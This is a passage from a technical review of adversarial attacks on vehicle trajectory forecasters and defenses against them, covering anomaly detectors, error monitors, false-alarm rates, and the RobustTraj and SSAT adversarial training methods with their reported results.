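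Their results on Argoverse 1, with two seconds of history at 10 Hz, are below. Each of the three attacks maximizes the error in its own column, with a cap of 1 m.

| Defense | ADE under attack | Sideways error under attack | Lengthways error under attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 m | 1.66 m | 3.78 m | 1.43 m |
| Filtering in training and use | 4.67 m | 1.45 m | 3.23 m | 1.50 m |
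| Filtering in use only | 4.32 m | 0.75 m | 3.54 m | 1.68 m |
| Heuristic augmentation | 4.62 m | 1.09 m | 3.24 m | 1.54 m |
| Data-driven augmentation | 4.53 m | 0.74 m | 2.73 m | 2.50 m |

None of the four methods reduces ADE under attack by more than 16%. Filtering at inference time more than halves the lateral error but barely changes the longitudinal error. This may be because an attacker can make a car appear faster by stretching its path evenly, which averaging does not undo.

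Data-driven augmentation does well against the two directional attacks but raises the clean ADE by 75%. On Argoverse 2, it raises the clean ADE from 0.79 to 1.99 m, and heuristic augmentation increases the longitudinal error under attack from 3.17 to 4.24 m. Jiao and colleagues suspect that augmentation suits image classification better than a regression task with so much context. Another possible cause is that a reconstructed history no longer fits the recorded future. By contrast, augmentation through a vehicle model lowered AgentFormer's clean error.

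### Detectors that learn from the scene

Acceleration is a weak signal when the sampling rate is high. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared an SVM on acceleration with more elaborate detectors, using the same two seconds of history at 10 Hz. They counted an altered history as an anomaly only if it caused an ADE above 5 m or a sideways error above 1.5 m. Their main score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random attacked history as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5.

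| Detector, on Argoverse 1 | Training data | AUC, attack on ADE | AUC, sideways attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | Normal and attacked | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| SVM on contrastive features | Normal and attacked | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| One-class SVM on the path | Normal only | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction error | Normal only | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Tracking noise may explain why the SVM on acceleration scored only 0.59 and 0.64 on Argoverse 2, even though a jagged perturbation at 10 Hz implies very large accelerations. If each recorded position has an independent error of about 5 cm, a normal history shows apparent accelerations of about √6 × 0.05/0.01 ≈ 12 m/s². At 2 Hz the same noise produces only 0.5 m/s².

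The better detectors start from 128 features that a forecasting network extracts from the paths, the map and the interactions between vehicles. In the contrastive detector, a second network condenses these features to 32 numbers. It is trained to place normal scenes close together and attacked scenes far from them, and an SVM then separates the two.

The reconstruction detector is trained without any attack examples. It compresses the features to ten numbers. Three represent the driver's intention (left, right or straight on), one represents the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and six have no assigned meaning. The detector then reconstructs the history from these numbers and flags it if the reconstruction differs greatly from the original.

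Detectors trained on one type of attack do worse on other types. When the contrastive detector was trained only on sideways attacks, its AUC against the attack on ADE fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The reported F1 scores imply a larger drop in the share of its alarms that are correct, from 82% to 62% when it catches 80% of attacked histories.

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) states that anomaly detectors can easily identify the paths produced by earlier attacks because those paths differ so much from human driving. Jiao and colleagues' results support this for the contrastive detector but barely for the simpler ones. Their attacks also targeted only the forecaster. An attacker can also follow the gradients of a neural-network detector, and detectors of altered images have performed poorly against attackers who do this.

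Schumann and colleagues point to Fan, Wang and Li's 2024 detector of altered histories as a way for a self-driving car to avoid being misled. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) divides the field into methods based on distances between paths, reconstruction error and prediction error. It finds the distance-based methods easy to interpret but prone to fail on noisy data.

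### Watching the forecast errors

Prediction error has one great attraction as a signal. An attacker can make the path as smooth as a real driver's, but the attack exists to make the forecast wrong, and sooner or later that error is visible. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats the sequence of errors as a stream whose distribution changes at some unknown moment, and weighs the delay in noticing the change against the rate of false alarms. The classic tool is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which updates a score S with every new error e:

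$$S_t=\max\!\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\Big)$$

Here f is the distribution of errors in normal operation and g is the distribution after the change. Errors that are more likely under g raise the score, and ordinary errors lower it towards zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. A single bad forecast usually doesn't trigger it, but a run of moderately bad ones can.

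Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that forecasters' normal errors fall into two modes, low in simple traffic and high in complicated traffic. The high mode accounted for 6% of errors with GRIP++ on highway recordings and 42% with FQA on Apolloscape. A fixed threshold would therefore raise false alarms in complicated traffic, so they adjust the threshold to the mode.

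Guo and Su (2026) describe their later detector in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs seen in normal data and does not require g to be known. Its AUC is 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on Apolloscape, against 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the 2025 version. When set to catch 95% of anomalies, it still has false-positive rates of 24%, 31% and 39%.

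These monitors look for any unfamiliar situation, such as a snow-covered junction, so an attack is only one possible cause of an alarm. Their main drawback as a defense is that they can measure a forecast's error only after the road user has moved. The ADE of a six-second forecast can't be computed until all six seconds have passed. A monitor could score just the first second, but even that may be too late if one falsely predicted lane change is enough to make the car brake hard. These monitors are better suited to detecting attacks that have to mislead many forecasts in a row.

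### False alarms by the hour

A self-driving car that tracks 20 road users at 10 Hz processes 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 720,000 histories an hour. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 7,200 of them, or two every second. Zhang and colleagues' rule, with a rate of 27%, would flag about 194,000.

The contrastive detector is better but would still raise far too many false alarms. Probably around 30% of the histories in the test were attacked, since detectors that did little better than guessing had an average precision of about 30%. Given that share, the contrastive detector's F1 score implies that it flagged 7 or 8% of normal histories while catching 80% of the attacked ones. At that rate, it would raise more than 50,000 false alarms an hour.

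Counting histories overstates the number of separate incidents. Two successive histories at 10 Hz share 19 of their 20 positions, so false alarms come in bursts. If a burst lasts two seconds on average, the 7,200 alarms amount to 360 incidents, or one every ten seconds. For the same reason, waiting for several alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if the alarms were independent.

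A detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.4 in a million to raise only one false alarm an hour, and demonstrating that rate takes millions of normal histories. If it flagged none of 100,000 normal histories, that would show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or 22 false alarms an hour.

Attacks are presumably rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a car meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving and the attack lasts three seconds. Even if the detector catches all 30 attacked histories, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 7.2 million false alarms over the same period, so only about 4 alarms in a million would be real.

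### After an alarm

How many false alarms a car can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the car only filters the flagged history and then forecasts as usual, so a false-alarm rate as high as 27% raised the error on clean histories by only 6%. The benefit was also modest, a 12% cut in error under attack.

Guo and Su want an early alarm so that the planner can fall back to safe behaviour. The planner could, for instance, discard the network's forecast and assume that the road user keeps its present speed and direction, but this assumption fails when the road user turns. Or it could avoid every place the road user could physically reach, but in dense traffic that may leave the car nowhere to go. Schumann and colleagues note that early self-driving cars were often so cautious that other drivers ran into them from behind, and a planner that fell back every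 ten seconds would risk the same kind of collision.

A drastic fallback would also give attackers a new target. An attacker currently needs a carefully computed path to make a self-driving car brake hard. If every alarm triggered hard braking, the attacker could cause it by driving jerkily beside the car. Slowing gently and leaving more room is safer, and does less harm when the alarm is false.

However it responds to an odd history, the car cannot disregard the road user. Zhang and colleagues found that some normal histories look just like attacked ones, and a driver who brakes suddenly or swerves around an obstacle is likely to produce such a history. Forecasts are worse in these moments even without an attack. On unaltered Apolloscape histories, ADE was 31% higher when average acceleration exceeded 1 m/s² than when it was lower. A moving average also shifts positions most where acceleration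 is greatest, so filtering after a false alarm would blur the manoeuvre that the self-driving car needs to detect.

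## Adversarial training of a probabilistic forecaster

Augmentation and filtering fail to undo most of the damage from an attack. Under an attack with a 0.5 m budget, the best combination reduced AgentFormer's error only from 5.09 to 4.14 m. Plain adversarial training reduces it to 3.81 m but raises the clean error by 35%. Cao and colleagues investigated why adversarial training works well on image classifiers but so poorly here, and developed RobustTraj, a modified version that reduces the error to 2.73 m and raises the clean error by less than 3%.

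In particular, they blame the forecaster's random codes, which spoil the search for harmful perturbations, and the way the perturbations keep changing during training, which makes the history hard to learn from.

### Where the randomness comes in

AgentFormer is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). One network f encodes the history X into a context f(X). From the context, the forecaster computes the mean μ and spread σ of a Gaussian distribution, draws a latent code Z from it, and decodes the context and the code together into a path. Five draws give five paths. Each code amounts to

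$$Z=\mu(X)+\sigma(X)\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

so all the randomness sits in ξ. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=-\mathbb E_{q(Z|Y,X)}\big[\log p(Y|Z,X)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z|Y,X)\,\|\,p(Z|X)\big)+\min_k\lVert\hat Y^{(k)}-Y\rVert^2$$

Here q is an extra encoder, used only in training, that receives the true future Y as well as the history. The first term is low when the decoder can rebuild Y from q's code. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q's codes differ from those the forecaster can draw without access to Y. The last term is the squared error of the predicted path closest to Y.

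Social-GAN, the other type of forecaster in the study, draws its codes from a fixed Gaussian and trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish forecasts from real paths.

### How sampling hides the gradient

Suppose a toy forecaster's path ends e = 1 + 4δ + 2ξ metres to the left of the true endpoint, where δ is a leftward shift of the history and ξ is random. With δ = 0, the path ends 1 m too far left on average, so an attacker should shift the history left. The gradient of e² with respect to δ is 8e, which has the same sign as e. But at δ = 0, e is negative whenever ξ is below −0.5, so the gradient points right in 31% of draws.

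Suppose the attacker takes two PGD steps of 0.25 m, with a new draw of ξ for each. Both steps go left in 58% of runs, which uses the full 0.5 m budget and puts the average path 3 m off. In the other 42%, the steps cancel or both go right, and the average path is still only 1 m off. If the attacker fixes ξ at zero, e is 1 m at the first step and 2 m at the second, so both steps go left in every run and the average path ends up 3 m off.

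Scoring only the closest of K paths makes this worse. The gradient then comes from that path alone, which is nearly equally likely to lie on either side of the truth. With five codes, the chance that the toy attack's first step goes left drops from 69% to about 56%.

Training with such an attack exposes the model to many perturbations that do little harm, and the model's measured error under attack is lower than its true worst-case error. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a similar effect in image classification. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a generative model before classification. Attacking with the randomness fixed showed that part of the apparent robustness came from random gradients, which steered attackers away from the most effective directions.

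Averaging the gradient over many draws also works, since the average in the toy example is 8(1 + 4δ), which has the right sign. But each extra draw requires another pass through the decoder at every PGD step of every training step.

### How a forecaster comes to ignore the history

During training, q has access to the true future when it computes the code, so the code can contain much of the information the decoder needs to predict that future. If perturbations make the history unreliable, the decoder can lower its loss by relying on the code and ignoring much of the history. In use, the true future is unknown, and the forecaster has to draw codes from a poor guess at their distribution. The Kullback–Leibler term discourages this reliance on the code, but not always strongly enough.

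Cao and colleagues support the idea with a lemma. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. If nothing bounds this constant, some network exists for which a small δ moves the encoded history by an arbitrarily large amount. The lemma follows directly from the definition and shows only that such magnification is possible, so experiments must determine whether training produces it.

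Their experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut each image into quadrants and trained a CVAE to generate the other three from the top-left one. They trained one model on clean quadrants and others on quadrants with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) or adversarial perturbations. They then combined the same set of codes with different quadrants. The clean model's digits depended on the quadrant, while the model trained on adversarial perturbations generated the same digit for a given code regardless of the quadrant.

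To measure the effect, they generated 10 images for each of 10,000 test digits and passed them to a classifier with 99% accuracy. The score was the classifier's average confidence in the digit that supplied the quadrant. A model that ignored its quadrant would score about 10%, since there are ten digits. The score fell as the noise increased. It fell faster with adversarial perturbations, and an adversarial budget of 0.1 was enough to make the model ignore its input.

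A car's past speed predicts its next position much better than the corner of a digit predicts the rest of the digit, so a forecaster gains more from using its input than the MNIST model did. Cao and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on AgentFormer, but its clean ADE rose from 1.86 to 2.52 m under plain adversarial training. Partial neglect of the history would cause such a rise, but other factors could too.

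### The RobustTraj procedure

One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of scenes from the recorded data and from extra scenes generated with a vehicle model.
2. Run two steps of PGD on the histories, with the most likely latent code in place of random ones.
3. Compute the usual loss on the altered histories, with the original futures as targets.
4. Compute the usual loss on the unaltered histories.
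5. Measure how far the perturbation has moved the encoded history.
6. Add the two losses and a multiple β of the encoded change, and update the weights.

The attack in step 2, which Cao and colleagues call the deterministic attack, solves

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \lVert \hat Y(X+\delta,\hat Z)-Y\rVert^2,\qquad \hat Z=\mu(X+\delta)$$

The most likely value of a Gaussian is its mean, so this is the toy attack with ξ fixed at zero. The code still depends on δ, and the gradient passes through the encoder, the code and the decoder. However, the attack targets one central path, while Cao and colleagues report the error of the best of five sampled paths.

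The weights then minimize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}(X+\delta,Y)+\mathcal L_{\text{total}}(X,Y)+\beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert_2$$

The middle term uses clean data, whose distribution stays the same throughout training, to give the network a fixed reference while the perturbations change. The last term penalizes the magnification that the lemma allows.

For the extra scenes, Cao and colleagues use a kinematic bicycle model and adjust each vehicle's acceleration and rate of change of curvature. Each vehicle gets a random direction d (forward, backward, left or right), and the optimizer minimizes

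$$(X-X_{\text{aug}})\cdot d+\gamma\,\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lVert X_{\text{aug}}-X_i\rVert+1}$$

The first term falls as the new path X_aug moves in direction d, so a path 0.6 m to the left scores −0.6 if d points left. The sum over the other n − 1 vehicles discourages collisions. A neighbour 4 m away adds 1/5, and one in the same place adds the maximum of 1, so whether this penalty prevents overlaps depends on the weight γ. A cap on the deviation keeps each path within its lane.

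An ordinary training step needs one forward and backward pass through the network. RobustTraj needs about four: two for PGD, one for the altered batch and one for the clean batch. Training with one PGD step gave different results, but using more than two gave about the same robustness and clean accuracy as using two. Cao and colleagues attribute the similarity to an adaptive step size, which lets even a short attack use the whole perturbation budget.

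### Results on nuScenes

The tests use AgentFormer, Social-GAN and a smaller AgentFormer with no map and one transformer layer instead of two. The attack takes 20 PGD steps with an L∞ budget of 0.5 or 1 m. In their reply to the conference reviewers, *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal*, Cao and colleagues add that they let the attacker alter the histories of all vehicles in the scene because this is the hardest setting to defend against. One malicious driver could do much less. All errors are best-of-5.

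| Forecaster and training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m version | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m | Clean ADE, 1 m version | Attacked ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| AgentFormer, plain adversarial | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
| AgentFormer, RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |
| Social-GAN, ordinary | 4.80 m | 10.52 m | 4.80 m | 20.15 m |
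| Social-GAN, plain adversarial | 6.43 m | 8.34 m | 6.55 m | 14.63 m |
| Social-GAN, RobustTraj | 4.95 m | 5.20 m | 5.07 m | 6.94 m |

On AgentFormer, RobustTraj cuts the error under a 0.5 m attack by 46%, compared with 25% for plain adversarial training. Under a 1 m attack, RobustTraj cuts the error by two thirds, while plain adversarial training does slightly worse than augmentation with filtering. RobustTraj also reduces the share of forecasts that leave the road under the 1 m attack from 30% to 7%. The miss rate, the share of cases in which even the best predicted path is too far off, falls from 88% to 51%, which is still higher than the roughly 30% on clean histories.

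Doubling the attack budget raises RobustTraj's attacked error surprisingly little, from 2.73 to 2.86 m. Suppose car A drives at a steady 10 m/s, with past positions −15, −10, −5 and 0 m along a road, and car B drives at 12.67 m/s, with past positions −17, −10.67, −4.33 and 2 m. A 1 m attack can turn both histories into −16, −10.33, −4.67 and 1 m, so a forecaster that relies on positions receives the same input for both cars. If both cars keep their speed, their true positions over the next six seconds are 10.7 m apart on average. Any single forecast path must then have an ADE of at least 5.3 m, averaged over the two cars, regardless of the training method.

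This limit does not apply to best-of-5 error, because five paths at different speeds can cover both cars. Slow and parked cars, which are common in cities, also lower the average error, since a forecaster can safely predict that a car that looks nearly stationary will stay put. Still, some of RobustTraj's robustness may come from a wider spread of paths, which is less useful to a planner than a steadier forecast. Scoring only the central path would show how much of the robustness comes from this spread.

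### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues tested the parts on the smaller AgentFormer. Besides the deterministic attack, they tried two others that also avoid random sampling but target only part of the network. The latent attack maximizes the perturbation's effect on q's distribution over codes, and the context attack maximizes its effect on the encoded history.

| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 m version | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m | Clean ADE, 1 m version | Attacked ADE, 1 m |
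|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 m | 6.86 m | 2.05 m | 11.53 m |
| Plain adversarial | 2.75 m | 5.44 m | 2.78 m | 9.20 m |
| Latent attack | 2.55 m | 4.10 m | 2.70 m | 4.71 m |
| Context attack | 2.47 m | 3.94 m | 2.59 m | 4.78 m |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 m | 3.88 m | 2.55 m | 4.35 m |
| … with penalty | 2.29 m | 3.76 m | 2.31 m | 4.28 m |
| … with penalty and clean loss | 2.23 m | 3.71 m | 2.19 m | 3.83 m |
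| … with penalty, clean loss and augmentation | 2.14 m | 3.69 m | 2.11 m | 3.82 m |

Replacing the sampled attack with the deterministic one accounts for about 90% of RobustTraj's reduction in error under attack relative to plain adversarial training, at both budgets. The latent and context attacks also achieve most of this reduction. At 0.5 m, training with the context attack gives an error under attack within 0.06 m of that from the deterministic attack, and a lower clean error. So removing the randomness seems to matter more than attacking the whole network end to end. The comparison may favor the deterministic attack, because the 20-step test attack appears to be a longer run of it.

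The other parts mostly restore clean accuracy. At 0.5 m, the deterministic attack alone leaves the clean error 0.56 m above that of the undefended model. The penalty removes 0.32 m of this, the clean loss 0.06 m and augmentation 0.09 m. The clean loss also adds robustness at the larger budget, lowering the attacked error from 4.28 to 3.83 m. Augmentation lowers the attacked error by 1 or 2 cm, which could easily be variation between training runs. Because Cao and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order, the table doesn't include results for the clean loss or augmentation without the penalty.

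One reviewer suggested choosing the latent code as part of the attack's optimization, which would be closer to the original best-of-K objective. The *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal* responds by citing the latent attack, but that attack still searches only over histories. Searching for the history that makes the forecast from the best available code as bad as possible would be a different and harder test.

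The rebuttal also compares RobustTraj with adversarial vertex mixup, a method from image classification that trains on blends of clean and adversarial inputs. On the smaller AgentFormer at 0.5 m, vertex mixup gave a clean ADE of 2.29 m and an attacked ADE of 5.34 m. Its clean error is well below that of plain adversarial training, but its attacked error is hardly better. This fits the ablation, in which mixing in clean data reduces clean error but robustness has to come mainly from a stronger attack during training.

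### The weight of the penalty

Cao and colleagues also varied β, again on the smaller AgentFormer. The results at β = 0.1 match the ablation's results for the deterministic attack with the penalty alone, so the sweep apparently leaves out the clean loss and augmentation. The result for β = 0 also comes from the ablation.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ADE | 2.61 m | 2.19 m | 2.29 m | 2.37 m | 2.39 m | 2.57 m |
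| Attacked ADE, 0.5 m | 3.88 m | 3.91 m | 3.76 m | 3.80 m | 3.78 m | 3.79 m |

Attacked error barely changes with β. Clean error falls sharply at the smallest β, then rises almost to its original level as β increases. Cao and colleagues chose 0.1, but 0.01 would have been defensible because it lowers clean error by 10 cm, though it raises attacked error by 15 cm.

A plausible explanation for the climb is that an encoder can lower the penalty by giving all histories nearly the same encoding, instead of by becoming stable. This makes the distance between f(X + δ) and f(X) small but leaves the forecaster little information about the history. A heavy penalty could thus bring back the neglect of the history that it was meant to prevent. The right weight also depends on the scale and length of the encoding, so 0.1 won't necessarily suit another forecaster.

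### Drivable perturbations in the training loop

Another reviewer suspected that adversarial training hurts clean accuracy because the norm ball allows zigzag paths. Cao and colleagues tested this by using Zhang and colleagues' physically constrained attack in RobustTraj's training loop. The change lowered the smaller AgentFormer's clean ADE from 2.14 m to 2.10 m but raised its attacked ADE from 3.69 m to 4.75 m at the 0.5 m budget.

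Training on more realistic perturbations therefore lowered the clean error by only 4 cm. In the AdvDO experiments, training AgentFormer against the same attack raised the clean error by 47%, while here the increase over the undefended model is about 2%. The model and other details differ, but the gap is so large that RobustTraj's other components probably explain much of it. The attacked error of 4.75 m was measured under an attack without physical limits, which puts the model trained on drivable paths at a disadvantage. The ranking might be different against an attacker who has to drive the path, though the standard RobustTraj also lowers the error under Zhang and colleagues' attack.

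### The planner test

Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that samples candidate paths along the road and picks the car's motion by model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes the next few seconds. The attack could shift a path by up to 1 m and summed the forecast error over consecutive frames, so that one altered path would mislead a series of forecasts. Other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and did not react to the self-driving car. The car collided in 10 cases with the undefended forecaster and avoided all 10 collisions with RobustTraj.

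The paper's introduction describes this as a 100% reduction in serious accidents. According to the rebuttal, the attack was so slow that Cao and colleagues generated only 10 scenarios, all of which ended in a collision when the forecaster was undefended. That rate is much higher than AdvDO's, which caused collisions in 12 of 150 scenes with one planner. The difference may come from the looser attack or from the choice of scenes.

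Even if the 10 cases were a random sample of such collisions, avoiding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that RobustTraj fails in fewer than about 26% of such cases. The undefended car crashed in every test scene, so the test can't show whether RobustTraj causes crashes where the undefended car drives safely, and it can't measure the net effect on accidents. It is also unclear from the description whether the attack was recomputed against RobustTraj or replayed from the undefended model, and a replayed attack would make the test much easier.

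### Signs of a failing run

Any of the failures described here can go unnoticed while the training loss falls. The checks below need no new theory and mostly reuse tools from the training loop.

| Sign | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a fixed code does far more damage than the training attack | Sampling hides the gradient | Compute the gradient repeatedly with fresh codes and count how often its signs change |
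| Clean error rises while the training loss falls | The decoder neglects the history | Give each car another car's history, aligned to the same present position and heading, and see how much the error grows |
| The penalty is close to zero but clean error keeps rising | The encoder gives all histories similar encodings | Divide the encoded change by the typical distance between the encodings of different cars |
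| Attacked error stays flat or falls as the budget grows | The attack gets stuck | Attack one fixed model at several budgets, with more steps and several random starts |
| Error is low under a 2-step attack and high under a 20-step one | The model has adapted to the short attack | Run the long attack on saved versions of the model during training |
| Attacked error falls on training scenes but rises on new ones | Overfitting | Keep a separate set of scenes for attacks and stop training when their error rises |
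| Best-of-5 error is low but most paths are poor | The paths have spread out | Score the central path and the average of all five |

Swapping histories between cars is the forecasting counterpart of the MNIST measurement. A forecaster that uses a car's history should do very badly when given another car's, because the speed will usually be wrong. If the error hardly changes, the network is relying on the map, the surrounding traffic and the average behaviour of cars.

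A single PGD run is a weak basis for judging attack strength because it can converge to a poor local optimum. Adding steps shows whether the run has converged, but detecting a poor optimum requires restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, uses 20 steps, as Cao and colleagues do, but runs the attack from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each example.

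It also helps to run any new attack on the undefended model first, to check whether it is stronger than existing attacks. At a reviewer's request, Cao and colleagues tried APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and often finds stronger perturbations of images. It raised the undefended model's ADE to 4.41 m at a 0.5 m budget and 4.97 m at 1 m, but ordinary PGD had raised the error more for both sizes of AgentFormer. RobustTraj's error of 2.54 m under APGD at 0.5 m is therefore weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

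### Newer forecasters

Almost no one seems to have published work on adversarial training with altered histories for the forecasters of 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists only three defenses for forecasters: adversarial training with domain-specific augmentation, a semi-supervised variant and a method based on causal inference. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues still described research on countermeasures as very limited, and their own defense averages forecasts over random noise. Related work trains whole driving systems. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) injects noise into the perception, prediction and planning modules of a single model and trains them towards a shared objective. This helps the forecasting module withstand disturbances from inside the system, which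 is a different problem from withstanding a driver who alters a path.

How much of RobustTraj would transfer to other forecasters depends on their architecture. SHARP, for example, decodes its paths from learned queries, so it has no random code to obscure the gradient, though the closest path can still change from one PGD step to the next. The penalty and the clean loss should transfer because they require only an encoder. A reviewer asked whether forecasters without sampling needed the method at all, and Cao and colleagues left that question for later work. Diffusion-based forecasters start from random noise and refine it over many steps, so obscured gradients may be a bigger problem for them than for AgentFormer.

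In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that three newer forecasters (FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer) lost less accuracy under attack when trained on the large and varied Argoverse 2 dataset than when trained only on roundabouts. Moving to a bigger dataset may therefore add some robustness even without adversarial training, so a designer who does this should measure the effect of adversarial training against a model trained on the same dataset without attacks.

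The inner attack takes much more computation when the forecaster is built on a language model. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 13 billion parameters, which receives the traffic scene as text. They judged gradients impractical at that size, so they used differential evolution, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate perturbations and keeps the most harmful. Changing a single feature of the surrounding vehicles, such as sideways speed, raised the error in predicted positions by 29%. Each perturbation takes many queries to the model, so repeating the search at every training step would take far more computation than RobustTraj's two PGD steps. Fine-tuning the model to write out its reasoning is a partial remedy that takes less computation.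 Wang and Liu found that it made the model more resistant, whereas longer fine-tuning could make it more vulnerable.

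## Adversarial training with labels for driving behaviour

Cao and colleagues trained RobustTraj against attacks that push a forecast as far as possible from the true path, and mostly tested it against attacks with the same aim. An attacker may want a more specific error, such as a forecast of a false lane change or burst of speed. Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training against one such goal to carry over poorly to others, and did not try it. Jiao and colleagues tried it in a 2023 paper, using a forecaster built around LaneGCN. They also developed SSAT (semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training), which trains the forecaster to recognize what the driver is doing as well as predict where the car will go.

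### Three attack goals

Jiao and colleagues attack ADE, the sideways (lateral) error and the lengthways (longitudinal) error. For the two directional goals they follow Zhang and colleagues, whose measure amounts to

$$D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-s_t)\cdot r_t$$

where p is the predicted position, s the true one and r a vector of length 1. For the lateral attack r points to the car's right, and for the longitudinal attack it points forward. Misses in the opposite direction count as negative, so ordinary errors largely cancel across scenes. On clean data, LaneGCN has an average lateral error of −0.01 m and a longitudinal error of −0.25 m, but an ADE of 1.32 m. A lateral error of 0.6 m under attack is therefore almost entirely the attack's doing, whereas an attacked ADE of 3.5 m includes more than a metre of ordinary error.

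Because r has length 1, D cannot exceed ADE. A forecaster with a small worst-case ADE must therefore also have small worst-case directional errors under attacks with the same budget. The reverse does not hold, since a forecaster can resist every attack that pushes its predictions to the right and still badly misjudge speed. In theory, then, the attacks used in training should maximize ADE.

Research on image classifiers gave reason to doubt that robustness to one kind of attack would carry over to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained classifiers against five types of perturbation. Training against strong elastic distortions made the classifiers less accurate under every other type. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical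 setting such trade-offs must exist. But transfer ought to be easier in the work of Jiao and colleagues, who mainly change the attacker's goal rather than the set of allowed perturbations, which is what these studies changed.

They also see a difficulty specific to forecasting, because a path, unlike an image, has no class label that the network can be trained to preserve under attack.

### A forecast made from ten numbers

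SSAT adds an encoder that compresses LaneGCN's 128 features into a latent code of ten numbers. The code has the same layout as in the reconstruction detector that several of the same researchers built. A small decoder then predicts the future path from the code alone.

| Part of the code | Size | Imposed distribution | When a label exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 1 | Log-normal | When the car is following another |
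| Manoeuvre: straight, left or right | 3 | Categorical | When the manoeuvre is clear over a long enough time |
| Everything else | 6 | Gaussian | Never |

Time headway is the time between one car passing a point and the car behind it passing the same point. A car 12 m behind another at 10 m/s has a headway of 1.2 s. Jiao and colleagues prefer headway to speed or acceleration because it is a fairly stable driver habit, while the other two change constantly. An earlier version of the paper, *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022), gives the log-normal parameters they fitted to Argoverse 1 as 0.0682 and 0.647. The median headway is then 1.07 s, with 95% of headways between about 0.3 and 3.8 s. The labels "left" and "right" each cover both turns and lane changes.

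Three small networks, called discriminators, keep the code close to these distributions. Each learns to distinguish the encoder's output from random samples of the distribution it enforces, and the encoder learns to fool it. This makes the model an adversarial autoencoder, in which the adversary is the discriminator, not an attacker on the road. AgentFormer uses a Kullback–Leibler term for a similar purpose, but Jiao and colleagues consider discriminators better suited to a mixture of such different distributions.

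### One training step

After ordinary training on clean data, SSAT handles each scene as follows.

1. Run PGD on the history of one car and leave the other cars' histories alone.
2. Forecast from the altered history, and skip the scene if the error stays below a threshold.
3. Compute the path loss against the recorded future. It is half the squared error below 1 m and grows only linearly above that, which limits the influence of huge misses.
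4. Where labels exist, compare the headway and manoeuvre in the code with those of the unaltered scene.
5. If the attack has changed the most probable manoeuvre, give the label loss extra weight.
6. Update the network on these losses together with those of the discriminators.

The label loss is

$$L_{\text{label}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i\log z_i+(g_{\text{lon}}-z_{\text{lon}})^2$$

where g holds the true labels and z the encoder's output under attack. Suppose a car is driving straight on with a headway of 1.2 s. Before the attack, the encoder gives "straight" a probability of 0.9 and estimates a headway of 1.1 s, for a loss of 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12. Under attack, it gives "left" 0.7 and "straight" only 0.2, and estimates 0.8 s. The loss rises to 1.61 + 0.16 = 1.77, and the change of manoeuvre triggers the extra weight. Jiao and colleagues want the network to get the manoeuvre right before it fine-tunes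 the positions.

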